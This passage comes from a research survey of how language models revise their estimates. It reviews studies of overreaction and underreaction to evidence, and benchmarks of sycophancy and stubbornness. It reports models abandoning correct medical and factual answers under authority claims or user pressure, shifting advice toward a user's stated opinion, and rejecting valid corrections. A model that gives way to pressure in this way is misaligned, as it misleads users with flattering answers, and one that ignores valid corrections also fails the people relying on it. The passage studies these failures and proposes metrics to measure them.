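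Some of this asymmetry may be medically correct, because equal changes in a measurement are not always equally strong evidence. If a patient's blood oxygen is at 95 percent, a drop of 10 points is an emergency, while a rise can add at most 5 points and means little. The rewritten records describe events that never happened, so there are no outcomes to compare the revised estimates with. The experiment can therefore show that stronger evidence produced larger revisions, but not that any revision was the right size.

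A model can respond to evidence in this orderly way and still predict badly. On the unaltered records, Qwen3-8B rated a patient who later needed a ventilator as higher risk than one who did not 54.5 percent of the time, barely better than chance.

The same model also gave too much weight to earlier estimates. Zeng and Zhang kept a patient's record fixed and changed only the previous risk estimate in the prompt. Raising that estimate from 10 to 90 percent raised the model's later estimate by 26 points, about a third of the 80-point increase. The effect was 24 points in a second group of patients, for whom the model estimated the need for drugs that support blood pressure.

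When the model could see its own previous assessment of a real patient, its error grew in 46 percent of cases and shrank in 30 percent. The average error rose by 0.4 to 3.6 points in all eight models that the researchers tested this way. These models had up to 32 billion parameters, and the larger ones were not consistently less affected. A previous assessment could still be useful if it contained information missing from the current record.

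### Experiments that the model chooses

Akke and colleagues studied estimates that change over ten rounds of experiments. In one task, the model looks for the best conditions for a chemical reaction by choosing among 4 bases, 12 ligands, 4 solvents, 3 concentrations and 3 temperatures, which make 1,728 combinations. In each round, it proposes five combinations and then sees how well they worked. Other tasks involve proteins and molecules for solar cells.

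The models did not state probabilities, so GPT-5-mini read each model's reasoning and estimated how likely the model thought each option was to be part of the best combination. The researchers also inferred these probabilities from the combinations the model chose, and the two sets of estimates correlated at 0.76.

All five models overreacted on every dataset in the analysis, by both measures. Their estimates moved further than their growing certainty could account for, and their estimates for options they had rated highly tended to fall. The models still overreacted after the researchers corrected for noise. The first results moved the estimates about three times as far as later ones. Some drop is natural as uncertainty shrinks, but the models still overreacted in later rounds.

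These tests can mistake an overconfident first estimate for overreaction. If a model starts out too sure that a certain solvent is best, the data will usually lower that estimate, and even a revision of the right size will look excessive. Unfounded confidence about chemistry is unlikely to be the main explanation here, because the model overreacted in much the same way when the researchers removed all the chemistry and gave the options unrelated names, such as kinds of cars, animals and trees. The readings could still overstate a model's confidence in a few options when its reasoning discusses only those.

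The results are compatible with the entrenchment that He, Shirado and colleagues found, where reasoning pushed estimates further toward the side they already favored. The model received new data in the laboratory tasks, but in the entrenchment tests it only reasoned for longer. The same model could become too sure of its view while it reasons and then abandon that view too quickly when it sees new data.

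The models also chose combinations very similar to the tested ones listed in the prompt, although 92 percent of their reasoning texts stated an intention to explore. Akke and colleagues then removed the table of past results from the prompt and let two of the models use the data only through a statistical tool. These two models' choices became more varied, which suggests that the visible table had been narrowing them.

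### Games with a calculable answer

In a game with known rules, a researcher can calculate how far each observation should move an estimate. *Miscalibrated Belief Updates in LLM Agents under Strategic Uncertainty* used two-player poker, with Llama 3.1 70B estimating what kind of hand its opponent held. The paper used two reference estimates, one based only on the cards and the other on both the cards and the opponent's bets. Bets carry information because players bet differently with strong and weak hands.

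Over 1,084 estimates, the model's estimates were slightly closer to the reference that ignored the bets than to the one that used them. It put the probability of very weak hands at 17 percent, when the correct figure was 66 percent. Yet its updates were three to six times too large and almost unrelated to the correct ones. The researchers describe the updates as nearly the same size however strong the evidence was.

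A model that always moves its estimate by the same amount can overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence in the same game. If it always moves by 3 dB, it moves three times as far as it should for an observation worth 1 dB and less than a third as far as it should for one worth 10 dB. Whether a study reports overreaction or underreaction then depends on the strength of the evidence it uses.

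The result covers one older model, and the model's stated numbers may be worse than its internal estimates. Sobotka and colleagues read the same model's internal activity in other games and found updates of about the right size in the early rounds.

It is also unclear what the estimate measures in the coin flips in Samanta and colleagues' benchmark. The researchers asked each model to "Predict the next flip" and used the token probability of "heads" as its estimate of the coin's bias. But someone who knows that a coin lands heads 75 percent of the time should still predict heads on every flip. If a model did the same, it would give "heads" a probability close to 100 percent, and the researchers would count that as an overreaction. The larger models' estimates could therefore have drifted toward 0 and 100 partly because those models understood the question better. The smaller models' failure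 to move far enough is harder to explain this way.

In a second task in the same benchmark, models had to learn a person's taste in films. The prompt described four types of viewer by their average ratings, and the model read 50 ratings by a new viewer, with the film titles removed. It then estimated the viewer's type and how they would rate another film. The researchers measured the share of probability that the model put in the wrong place. For the viewer's type, this was 61 percent in the 3-billion-parameter Llama and 45 percent in the 70-billion-parameter one. For the film rating, it was 28 percent in the smaller model and 53 percent in the larger one.

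So larger models were better at working out who the viewer was but worse at giving probabilities for the next rating. A tendency to pick the most likely answer could also explain this, since real ratings by one type of viewer vary. The models could not have matched the reference exactly, because the reference used each type's full range of ratings and the prompt gave only averages.

In a third task, the models read a patient's symptoms in several steps and rated the case's urgency on a four-level scale. They often raised "urgent" cases to "emergency," with error rates of 54 to 95 percent. The larger models also lowered cases that needed observation to "routine," so caution could explain only some of their errors.

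The way the evidence was presented also affected the models' estimates. Five of the seven models gave the correct level a probability 5 to 17 points lower after talking with a simulated patient than after reading the same facts as onlookers. In the coin task, the smaller models' estimates followed visibly different paths depending on whether they saw the flips one at a time or all in one prompt.

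### What decides the direction of the error

Whether a model moved too little or too much can depend on what its update is compared with. Suppose a model raises its estimate from 50 to 60 percent after a news report. It moved too little compared with human forecasters who went from 50 to 70 percent, but if only 55 percent of such events later happen, it moved too much and the forecasters overshot by even more. The apparent conflict between the news study and the laboratory study could therefore exist even if their models behaved identically.

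The domain matters partly because typical evidence is stronger in some domains than in others. Most of the findings in the biology study were weak, and a model that changes its estimates by similar amounts regardless of the strength of the evidence will overreact to weak findings. Edwards reported the same pattern in people, who moved too little on strong evidence and too much on observations that were almost uninformative. In the clinical study, however, the average rise was nearly three times as large for strongly worse measurements as for slightly worse ones. One possible reason is that medical texts often list dangerous oxygen levels or breathing rates, while few texts explain how well a drug's effect in one cell line predicts its effect in another.

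A first estimate can shift the apparent error in either direction, depending on whether it is too extreme or too cautious. Seeing that estimate can also keep the model's later one closer to it, as seeing previous risk assessments did in the clinical study. Researchers comparing models should therefore check how accurate the models' first estimates are before judging their updates.

How far a model moves may also depend on whether the evidence is given as numbers or as prose. The clearest reports of overreaction involve experimental results in a standard format, while most reports of too little movement involve news. But the study by Yuan and colleagues also used the smallest models and a human reference, so wording is only one of several possible explanations. Li and colleagues gave models coin tosses either as a full sequence or only as totals, and found that even numerical evidence can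 carry different weight in different forms. A direct test would give one model the same finding in separate sessions, once as a measured effect with its margin of error and once as a sentence from a news report, and compare the two updates.

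## Robust or stubborn: tests where the right answer is known

A small update may mean either that a model has recognized a bad argument or that no argument changes its estimate. Researchers can distinguish the two cases on questions with a known answer, because they know which arguments should change the estimate.

A flip rate alone can't distinguish a robust model from a stubborn one, because a model that ignores evidence could get a perfect score. *FIGS* (2026) took an existing sycophancy test that counts flips and applied it to 55 conversations in which GPT-5.6 Luna, a 2026 model, received new evidence that could justify a revision. The test recorded a flip in 25 of them.

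### Readiness to move and discrimination

Suppose three models each read 50 valid arguments, which give good reasons for the right answer, and 50 invalid ones, which argue for a wrong answer. The table shows how many percentage points they moved, on average, toward each argument's conclusion.

| Model | Valid arguments | Invalid arguments | Readiness to move | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
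| A | 18 | 2 | 10 | 16 |
| B | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Readiness to move is the average of a model's movement for valid arguments and its movement for invalid ones, and discrimination is the first minus the second. Both measures are needed to tell the three models apart. A and B have the same readiness to move, although A responds mainly to valid arguments and B responds to everything. B and C have the same discrimination, although B is gullible and C is stubborn.

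If a test contains only invalid arguments, C even looks slightly better than A, because it moves 1 point instead of 2.

Low readiness also limits discrimination. A model that moves 1.8 points for valid arguments and 0.2 for invalid ones has a discrimination of only 1.6, but its two movements have the same ratio as A's. Multiplying its updates by ten would make them match A's, while no multiplier would do the same for B or C. The ratio is therefore worth reporting alongside the difference.

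Noise makes models look more alike if researchers ignore the direction of each change. Suppose every answer has a standard deviation of 5 points. The average absolute change for A would be about 18 points for valid arguments and 6 for invalid ones, which cuts its apparent discrimination from 16 to 12. C would appear to move almost 6 points for both kinds of argument. Researchers can avoid this problem by averaging signed changes, because every argument in these tests supports a particular answer.

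### Valid corrections against misleading ones

*Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs* (Tan, Chin and colleagues, 2025) introduces a paired test called DuET-PD. A model answers a multiple-choice question, then reads three messages that argue for a wrong option if its answer was right, or for the right option if its answer was wrong. After each message the researchers ask the original question again but leave this exchange out of the conversation, so the model never sees its interim answers.

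The questions cover academic and professional knowledge, as well as safety, where exactly one option is the safe response. The messages come in seven styles, from simply repeating an answer to appealing to evidence, authority or emotion. Tan and colleagues tested nine models from 2023 and 2024, then trained two versions of one of them, Llama 3.1 8B. They trained one version only to resist misleading messages and the other to accept valid corrections as well.

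The table gives the share of answers that had changed after three messages. Readiness and discrimination are calculated as before, but from these shares rather than from movements in an estimate.

| Model | Questions | Changed by valid corrections | Changed by misleading messages | Readiness | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (2024) | Knowledge | 85% | 51% | 68 | 34 |
| Llama 3.1 8B (2024) | Knowledge | 99% | 97% | 98 | 2 |
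| GPT-4o | Safety | 26% | 12% | 19 | 14 |
| GPT-4o mini (2024) | Safety | 64% | 24% | 44 | 39 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Safety | 72% | 94% | 83 | −23 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained to resist | Safety | 1% | 1% | 1 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained on both | Safety | 70% | 14% | 42 | 56 |

The untrained Llama behaved like model B on knowledge questions, and the version trained to resist behaved like model C on safety questions. Tested only with misleading messages, that version would have seemed close to ideal, since it gave up fewer than 1 percent of its right answers. Training on both kinds of message moved the model much closer to model A on safety questions. It helped far less on knowledge questions, where the model still gave up 74 percent of its right answers after misleading messages.

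Tan and colleagues describe a trade-off in which more capable models become less adaptable. They cite knowledge questions, where GPT-4o accepted 85 percent of valid corrections and Llama 3.1 8B accepted 99 percent. But Llama accepted nearly all messages, including misleading ones, and GPT-4o had the highest discrimination of the nine models on those questions. The safety results support the claim better, because GPT-4o rejected about three quarters of valid corrections and its discrimination was well below that of the smaller model in its family. Five of the seven open-weight models had negative discrimination on safety questions, which means that misleading messages changed their answers more often than valid ones did.

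### Helpful changes minus harmful ones

Kim and Khashabi (2025), in *Challenging the Evaluator*, took their arguments from real disagreements between models. They gave questions from five multiple-choice datasets to eight models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4.1, DeepSeek V3 and Llama 4 Maverick, and looked for pairs of models that had answered differently. Each model in a pair then read the other's answer as a challenge to its own, and the challenger was right whenever the tested model was wrong.

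Their "correction rate" is a form of discrimination:

correction rate = share of wrong answers that change to the challenger's answer − share of right answers that change to it

| How the model met the other answer | Answers changed | Correction rate |
|---|---|---|
| Both answers side by side, to be judged | 43.6% | 24.6 |
| Formal challenge with full reasoning | 56.1% | 21.1 |
| Formal challenge with the answer only | 24.1% | 15.2 |
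| Blunt, informal assertion of the answer | 84.5% | 17.1 |

The blunt assertion changed the most answers but had one of the lowest correction rates. Adding full reasoning to a formal challenge more than doubled the share of answers that changed but raised the correction rate by only 6 points, because the reasoning also made wrong challenges more convincing.

The quality of the reasoning had some effect. In a sample of 319 challenges with full reasoning, another model scored both sides' arguments on a 25-point scale. When the tested model changed its answer, the challenger's reasoning scored 0.9 points higher on average than the model's own. When it kept its answer, its own reasoning scored 2.6 points higher. The scores varied widely, with a standard deviation of about 7 points in the cases where the model changed its answer.

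Kim and Khashabi describe the correction rate as a net gain in accuracy, but it isn't one. The gain also depends on how often the model was right to begin with:

change in accuracy = share wrong at first × rate of helpful changes − share right at first × rate of harmful changes

The blunt assertion corrected 92.9 percent of wrong answers and changed 75.7 percent of right ones to wrong. If half the first answers are right, accuracy rises by 8.6 points, which is half the correction rate (the difference between those two percentages). If 90 percent are right and users challenge right and wrong answers equally often, accuracy falls by 59 points. Even the side-by-side comparison, which had the best correction rate, would then lower accuracy by 22 points. To benefit from being challenged at random, a strong model therefore has to be far better than a weak one at telling its right answers from its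 wrong ones.

### Wrong answers that stay wrong

In *PARROT*, Celebi, Ezerceli and El Hussieni (2025) separate "robust correct" answers from "stubborn errors." They put 1,302 multiple-choice questions to 22 models released from 2023 to 2025, asking each question twice. The second version added a confident claim, attributed to an expert in the field, that a particular wrong option was right.

| First answer | After the false claim | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
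|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Stayed right (robust correct) | 238 | 1,191 |
| Right | Adopted the claim | 698 | 7 |
| Right | Changed to another wrong answer | 3 | 3 |
| Wrong | Had already given the claimed answer and kept it | 125 | 35 |
| Wrong | Kept a different wrong answer (stubborn error) | 15 | 45 |
| Wrong | Adopted the claim | 222 | 5 |
| Wrong | Changed to another wrong answer | 0 | 2 |
| Wrong | Changed to the right answer | 1 | 14 |

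GPT-5 agreed with the false claim on 47 questions, or 3.6 percent. On 35 of these it had already given the same wrong answer without hearing the claim, so it changed its answer to match the claim on only 12. The paper's headline figure for robustness is 100 percent minus the rate of agreement. GPT-5 therefore scores 96 percent, with its 45 stubborn errors counted as robust, but it answered correctly both times on 91.5 percent of questions.

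Celebi and colleagues also found that the false claim raised GPT-4's probability for the claimed option by an average of 69 percentage points. For GPT-4.1, a 2025 model, the average rise was 2 points.

The name "stubborn error" is misleading because the expert's claim in this test was always false. A model that kept its own wrong answer had therefore rejected a false claim. The test included no correct claims, so it doesn't show whether the model would have accepted one.

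#### A hidden advantage for valid corrections

The counts also show a weakness in the two paired designs. GPT-4 adopted the false claim on 74 percent of the questions it had answered correctly and on 93 percent of those where it had given a different wrong answer. The claims were false in both groups, so the 19-point gap can't come from recognizing good arguments. More likely, the model was less sure of its wrong answers.

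Both Tan and colleagues and Kim and Khashabi gave models valid arguments only when the model's answer was wrong, and invalid arguments only when it was right. Some of the discrimination they report between valid and invalid arguments could therefore come from models holding wrong answers less firmly than right ones. That tendency is useful because it improves accuracy after a challenge, but a model can have it without being able to tell a good argument from a bad one.

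A fairer test would start from the same answer and present a valid argument in one session and an invalid one in another, matched for length and tone. If the test counts changed answers, this works only when the first answer is wrong, because a valid argument has nothing to correct when the model is already right. If the test measures probabilities, it works from any starting point short of certainty. For example, if a model gives the right option a 60 percent probability, a valid argument can raise that figure and an invalid one can lower it.

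### Holding firm under clinical pressure

A training method can look excellent when a model only has to accept corrections, but fail badly when the model also has to keep correct answers under pressure. *When Correct Beliefs Collapse* (Xiao, Tian and colleagues, May 2026) showed this with medical questions. It used 800 questions that GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash had all answered correctly in a preliminary round. Nine models from 2024 and 2025, including those three, then answered the questions and faced three rounds of escalating pressure.

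The pressure took four forms: repeated doubt, the authority of a senior doctor, an appeal to patient safety, and a plausible but false argument about physiology. The researchers describe all four as pressure without new evidence, but the last includes an argument, so it also tests how well the model judges content.

Models that knew the right medical answer did not always keep it. GPT-4o first answered 98 percent of the questions correctly, but it kept only 42 percent of those right answers through the third round. It gave up 16 percent of them under repeated doubt, 58 percent after the safety appeal, 63 percent after false physiology and 96 percent after the senior doctor. Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-R1 each kept more than 85 percent of their right answers overall, while Llama 3.1 8B kept fewer than 2 percent.

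Xiao and colleagues then tested whether training could help without making models impossible to correct. They gave a model valid clinical evidence when its first answer was wrong, and pressured it without evidence when its first answer was right. They compared three training methods, including the balanced one from Tan and colleagues.

| Training method | Valid corrections accepted | Right answers kept under pressure | Overall score |
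|---|---|---|---|
| Tan and colleagues' balanced training | 98.0% | 11.2% | 35.7% |
| Persuasion-balanced training, an earlier method | 78.4% | 61.4% | 68.4% |
| Xiao and colleagues' own training | 59.7% | 99.8% | 90.0% |

The middle column comes from a separate part of the study that used Llama 3.1 8B. The other two columns apparently come from the same model.

The model that accepted 98 percent of valid corrections scored only 36 percent overall because it accepted almost everything else too. This fits Tan and colleagues' own finding that their training worked much better on safety questions than on knowledge questions.

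As their own remedy, Xiao and colleagues trained models on DeepSeek-R1's replies to clinical cases, including replies that kept to the right answer under pressure. Before training, Llama 3.1 8B abandoned 98 percent of its right answers by the third round. Afterward, it abandoned 0.2 percent. The improvement depended on the examples of keeping to the right answer under pressure. When trained only on DeepSeek-R1's first answers, which had the same kind of sound reasoning but involved no pressure, the model still abandoned 94 percent.

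The remedy's drawback is that the trained model rejected 40 percent of valid corrections. At that rate, a model used in a hospital would keep a wrong diagnosis in two of every five cases where someone had supplied the evidence against it. The comparison doesn't include the untrained model, so it doesn't show how much of this resistance came from the training.

The overall score also favors firmness, because the first answer was right about three quarters of the time and the score is close to an average of the first two columns weighted by that share. If fewer than about 30 percent of first answers were right, the model that accepts almost everything would score higher than the one that holds firm. Discrimination, the share of corrections accepted minus the share of right answers lost, doesn't depend on how often the first answer was right. It is about 9 points for Tan and colleagues' method,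 40 for persuasion-balanced training and 60 for the new remedy, which is the best of the three by this measure too.

#### Training for one behavior can damage the other

Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, found a similar conflict outside medicine. They measured how often four small models, released in 2024 and 2025, gave up right answers under unsupported pressure and how often the models corrected wrong answers after reading a reference note. Llama 3.1 8B gave up 71 percent of its right answers and corrected 61 percent of its wrong ones, so it changed its answers more often in response to pressure than to evidence. Qwen3 8B gave up 17 percent and corrected 54 percent.

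On one fact-checking dataset, training Llama 3.1 8B to resist pressure cut the share of right answers it gave up by 33 percentage points, but also cut the share of wrong answers it corrected after reading a note by 54 points. Ma and colleagues also trained each model on both behaviors together, but this failed to improve both in 7 of the 16 combinations of model and dataset.

### Content without social pressure

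When a user disputes an answer and gives reasons, a model might change its answer because of the reasons or because of the disagreement. In *Who Flips?*, Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues (2026) removed the disagreeing person. They instructed a model to write an argument of one to ten sentences for a wrong option. In a new session, a model answered the question and, if it was right, read the argument, which was presented as a piece of reasoning with no named source. The seven models ranged from Llama 3.1 8B (2024) through GPT-5.1 (2025) to Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5 (both 2026), all with their reasoning modes turned off.

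Arguments alone overturned many right answers. The share overturned ranged from 17.5 percent for Qwen3.5 35B to 97.3 percent for Llama 3.1 8B, with GPT-5.1 at 23.4 percent. Longer arguments were hardly more effective on average, although they changed the answers of the two smaller Qwen3.5 models more often.

Nikeghbal and colleagues then showed each model the same arguments, adding only a note that the model itself had written them in an earlier session. The flip rate rose in every model, by 7 points on average and by 19 in Qwen3.5 4B. Since the arguments were unchanged, the increase was a response to the note. Comparing the two flip rates is a useful way to measure the effect of a source separately from that of its arguments.

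The model that read the argument accounted for 77 percent of the variation in flip rates, and the model that wrote it accounted for 12 percent. When the researchers picked the most effective available argument for each question, Qwen3.5 9B's flip rate rose from 46 to 69 percent, while GPT-5.1's rose only from 21 to 24 percent, an increase that could be due to chance.

This experiment can't show that GPT-5.1's steadiness is good judgment. All of the arguments were wrong, so a model like A and a model like C would get similar scores. To tell them apart, researchers would also need to give the same models arguments for the right answer after they had answered incorrectly.

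Tan and colleagues fill part of this gap by comparing messages that only repeated an answer with messages that also argued for it, for both valid and misleading corrections. For the two GPT-4o models, adding evidence raised the acceptance of valid corrections from 78 to 86 percent and of misleading ones from 32 to 41 percent. The evidence made the models more likely to change their answers, but no better at telling valid corrections from misleading ones. The seven open-weight models changed their answers slightly less often when the messages included evidence, so the assertion alone seems to account for most of the changes.

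Models can respond differently to different kinds of pressure, even when the user gives no argument. Huang and Zhang tested eleven models from 2025 and 2026 with users who stated the opposite opinion and users who merely disputed the answer. On moral questions, a model's susceptibility to one kind of user barely predicted its susceptibility to the other. A stated opinion moved GPT-5 mini's verdicts by 38 percentage points, while a mild dispute moved them by only 5. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the figures were 13 and 22 points. On arithmetic problems, one model reworked the problem under pressure and corrected itself, while another abandoned right answers without showing any new work.

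Disputing a model's answer without naming an alternative is also an unfair test of whether the model can be corrected, because it has to find the right answer by itself. In *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026), a small Qwen model and a small Llama model abandoned right answers 42 and 43 percent of the time under pushback, but moved from a wrong answer to the right one only 13 and 14 percent of the time under the same pushback. There are usually more wrong answers than right ones, so even switching at random would do more harm than good.

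### Scoring every step exactly

The cleanest way to score both failures is to use a small artificial world in which a program can work out the correct conclusion after every message. *When Should Models Change Their Minds?* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, May 2026) does this with a benchmark called BeliefTrack. In one of its two tasks, the model sees groups of three numbers, each group marked as fitting or not fitting a hidden rule, and must list every rule from a given set that is still possible. In the other, it uses instrument readings to narrow down the possible faults in a circuit.

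A simplified example has three possible rules: the numbers ascend, they add up to more than 10, or the largest is at most 5 above the smallest. If 1, 2, 3 fits, the second rule is impossible. If 1, 2, 9 also fits, only the ascending rule remains. A further fitting example, such as 2, 4, 12, rules out nothing more, so the answer should stay the same. If the next piece of information is instead a correction that 1, 2, 9 did not fit, the ascending rule becomes impossible and the third rule is possible again.

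Xu and colleagues call an error after redundant evidence a "failed stay" and an error after a correction a "failed update." They ran each case three times and counted it as a failure if any run produced an error.

| Model | Task | Failed stay | Failed update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B (2024) | Number rules | 99% | 98% |
| Qwen3.5 9B (2026) | Number rules | 47% | 60% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | Circuits | 43% | 63% |
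| Qwen3.5 9B, trained on number rules | Number rules | 6% | 8% |
| Qwen3.5 9B, trained on number rules | Circuits | 20% | 21% |

The three-run rule makes failures look more frequent than they would be for a user. If the runs were independent, a rate of 47 percent would correspond to an error in about 19 percent of single runs, and 60 percent to about 26 percent. Larger models also made mistakes in a pilot that mixed irrelevant material into the number task. The error rates of GPT-5.2, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen3.5-Plus, all from 2025 or 2026, ranged from 20 to 47 percent.

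The scores show exactly whether an answer is right, but they don't reliably show whether the model changed it. A model that already had the wrong list before the redundant evidence and kept it counts as a failed stay. This matters most for Qwen2.5 7B, whose failure rates near 100 percent may only mean that it couldn't do the task. For Qwen3.5 9B, both errors became more common as the relevant evidence got further back in the conversation, which suggests that losing track of evidence is part of the problem.

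Training reduced both failures together, unlike much of the training in the clinical and fact-checking studies. Xu and colleagues rewarded the model for how closely its list matched the correct one, not for holding firm or giving way as such. The model also improved on circuits and became much better at ignoring irrelevant pressure, although its training included neither. Robustness and readiness to accept corrections therefore don't have to conflict, at least where a program can check every answer.

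## Robust or stubborn: questions without an agreed answer

On ethical and philosophical questions, no answer key shows which arguments should change a model's estimate. Suppose a model gives a 40 percent probability that insects are conscious, then lowers it to 25 percent after reading an argument about the size of their brains. Nobody can check whether the change made the estimate more accurate. Long-range forecasts have the same problem in practice, because researchers can't wait until 2100 to learn whether people will live permanently on Mars by then.

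To tell robustness from stubbornness on such questions, researchers need some other way of deciding which considerations deserve a response.

### Expert ratings of arguments

People who disagree about a conclusion can often agree on the merits of an argument about it. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld et al., 2026) gives the example of utilitarianism, a moral theory that judges actions by how much good they do overall. Philosophers disagree about whether it is correct. But if someone defends it only for finite amounts of good, the objection that it struggles with infinite amounts is nearly irrelevant, as both supporters and critics can see.

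Their dataset, LMCA (Language Model Conceptual Argumentation), is based on this idea. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) describes a version with 560 position texts, 1,461 arguments against them and 2,140 expert ratings. The topics include philosophy, decision theory and the risks of advanced AI. Experts score each argument from 0 to 1 on seven dimensions, including centrality (how much the position depends on the point under attack), strength (how successful the attack is) and an overall score.

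One position is an argument meant to derive a moral conclusion from purely factual premises. Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline, and all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true, so Bertie ought to marry Madeline. One critique is that the first premise already contains an "ought." Three experts gave this critique overall scores of 0, 0 and 0.05, since the premise is only about what someone believes, but Claude Opus 4, a 2025 model, gave it 0.9. Another critique is that the second premise is the moral one, because it implies that people ought to do whatever Aunt Dahlia thinks they ought to do. The same experts gave this critique 0.95, 1 and 1.

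To find out how far experts agree, four researchers independently rated the same 52 critiques, and two others rated some of them. They then spent seven to eight hours discussing their disagreements and reduced nearly all the large ones to 0.3 or less. They largely agreed on the strength of one critique even though they held opposite views about its conclusion. Three large disagreements remained, including one about whether the position already accounted for the critique's point. The raters were a small group, and Cooper and colleagues acknowledge that others might have agreed less.

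Researchers have mainly used LMCA to test models as judges of arguments. The research organization Epoch AI reports 100 times the correlation between a model's overall ratings and the experts' average rating. Expert ratings are noisy, so even an ideal judge would score about 85. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) also has models rate the critiques and compares their scores with an expert's. These tests don't show whether reading a critique changes a model's own estimate.

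### Plotting movement against strength

LMCA could also be the basis for a test of updating. What follows is a proposal. A researcher would ask a model how likely a position is to be correct, then ask again in a new session with one critique added. After repeating this for many critiques, the researcher would plot each fall in the estimate against the critique's rated strength and fit a line:

fall in the estimate = value at zero strength + slope × rated strength

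The value at zero measures gullibility, or how far the model moves in response to a critique with no force. The slope measures discrimination, or how much further it moves when a critique completely refutes the position. Model A in the previous section moved 18 points for valid arguments and 2 for invalid ones, so its line would start at 2 and have a slope of 16. Model B, which moved 10 points for everything, would have a flat line at 10, and the stubborn model C would have one at 1.

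The best measure of a critique's overall strength for this plot is probably the centrality of the point it attacks multiplied by the strength of the attack. Cooper and colleagues recommend using only this product, because raters often can't tell a weak attack on a central point from a strong attack on a minor one.

Errors in the expert ratings would make a good model look worse. If an ideal judge's ratings correlate with the experts' at 0.85, then 0.85², or 72 percent, of the variance in the experts' ratings reflects real differences in quality. If the rest is independent error, the fitted slope will be 72 percent of the true slope, and the fitted value at a rating of zero will rise by 28 percent of the true slope times the average rating. The average was about 0.3 for overall scores in an earlier version of the dataset. With that average, Model A would appear to have a slope of 11.6 and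 a gullibility of 3.3. Averaging several experts' ratings of each critique would reduce the distortion.

A model could also get a positive slope without understanding the arguments. In LMCA, critiques written by models are disproportionately weak, and long critiques written by the researchers are almost always strong. A model that revised its estimates more after longer texts would therefore seem to tell strong critiques from weak ones. It is safest to compare critiques of the same position that are similar in length and style, but relatively few positions have both strong and weak critiques.

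A strong critique of an argument sometimes gives no reason to revise an estimate of whether its conclusion is true. If someone argues that the Earth is round because a psychic said so, a critique can refute the argument without making a round Earth any less likely. Researchers should therefore choose conclusions that depend on the argument being criticized, or ask the model how well the argument supports its conclusion.

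The model may also have thought of the objection before giving its first estimate. To check this, the researcher could ask the model in a separate session to list the main objections to the position. If the list includes the objection, a small change in the estimate is weak evidence of stubbornness.

It would also help to have the model rate each critique. If it rates the bad Aunt Dahlia critique 0.9 and then changes its estimate a lot, it has misjudged the argument. If it rates the critique 0 and still moves its estimate 10 points, it is responding to an argument it rated worthless. These errors need different fixes, and the size of the update alone can't distinguish them.

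*Echoes of Agreement* (2025) ran a related test using an IBM dataset of arguments rated for quality. Models gave their opinion of a claim on a Likert scale, with and without a supporting or opposing argument, and the study examined how the argument's strength affected the answers. The IBM arguments are only a sentence or two long, and crowd workers rather than experts rated them. The study measures the size of the shift as the average absolute change, which includes the noise floor.

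### Considerations that should not matter

Researchers can avoid rating arguments by changing something that should make no difference. *Normative Robustness as a Frontier for Non-Verifiable Reasoning in LLMs* (Tennant, Henke and colleagues, 2026) did this in 48,000 simulated conversations about 200 moral dilemmas. In one dilemma, the user needs supplies for a charity event, but the only affordable ones come from sweatshops. The user gives one reason for buying them and one against, then asks what to do.

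The researchers varied the order of the two reasons, whether they came in one message or two, whether the user stated an opinion, and whether the user later added something new. A judge model scored the final advice from −1 (definitely don't do it) to 1 (definitely do it). The researchers tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 Pro.

| Change to the conversation | Effect on the final advice |
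|---|---|
| A cheerful, irrelevant remark, for instance about the weather | Average shift of at most 0.03 |
| The user's stated opinion | Average shift of 0.04 to 0.13 toward it in three models, none reliably detected in Claude Opus 4.6 |
| Order of the two reasons | Reversed in 13 to 22 percent of cases |
| One message or two | Reversed in 10 to 24 percent of cases |
| A new, relevant constraint | Average shift of up to 0.66 |

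No model passed every test. The shift toward the user's opinion was small on average, at most 6.5 percent of the two-point scale, but reached 1.5 points in individual cases.

Adding a relevant constraint is an essential control, because a model that never changed its advice would pass all the other tests. In the charity dilemma, the user adds that the event starts in ten minutes and that its main donor publicly boycotts the store. Claude Opus 4.6 responded least to such additions. In dilemmas that an AI agent might face, it moved by only 0.15 on average when the new constraint favored the action.

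A small change in advice could reflect stubbornness or justified caution. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the constraints to argue against each model's earlier advice. One researcher checked a sample of them for relevance and natural wording, but nobody rated how far the constraints should change the advice. The experiment can therefore show that a model responds to relevant considerations, but not that it responds enough.

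The effect of order is also open to interpretation. It was reliable only when the reasons came in separate messages, and the later reason usually had more influence. Tennant and colleagues note that a user who objects after hearing the model's advice may be revealing which way they lean. The dilemmas were chosen for having no obvious answer, so a small shift could reverse the advice. Because of the cost, the researchers used only one random seed per model, so the reversal rates include any changes that an exact repeat would have produced.

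The result for irrelevant remarks is an average for each dilemma, so shifts in opposite directions cancel, and it doesn't show that the advice stayed the same every time. Small talk about the weather is also easy to recognize as irrelevant. *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026) did find effects, mostly in smaller models and more weakly in GPT-4.1. It cautions that moral irrelevance is subjective and depends on context. A distractor that resembles a real moral consideration makes a harder test, but people are less likely to agree that it should have no effect.

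### What persuades people

Another possible standard is how people respond to the same arguments. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (Chen, Chen and Li, 2026) uses 3,016 pairs of replies from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion, invite others to challenge it, and mark any reply that changed their view. Both replies in a pair responded to the same post, but only one had persuaded the poster. Eight models played the poster, read each reply, and judged whether it changed "their" view.

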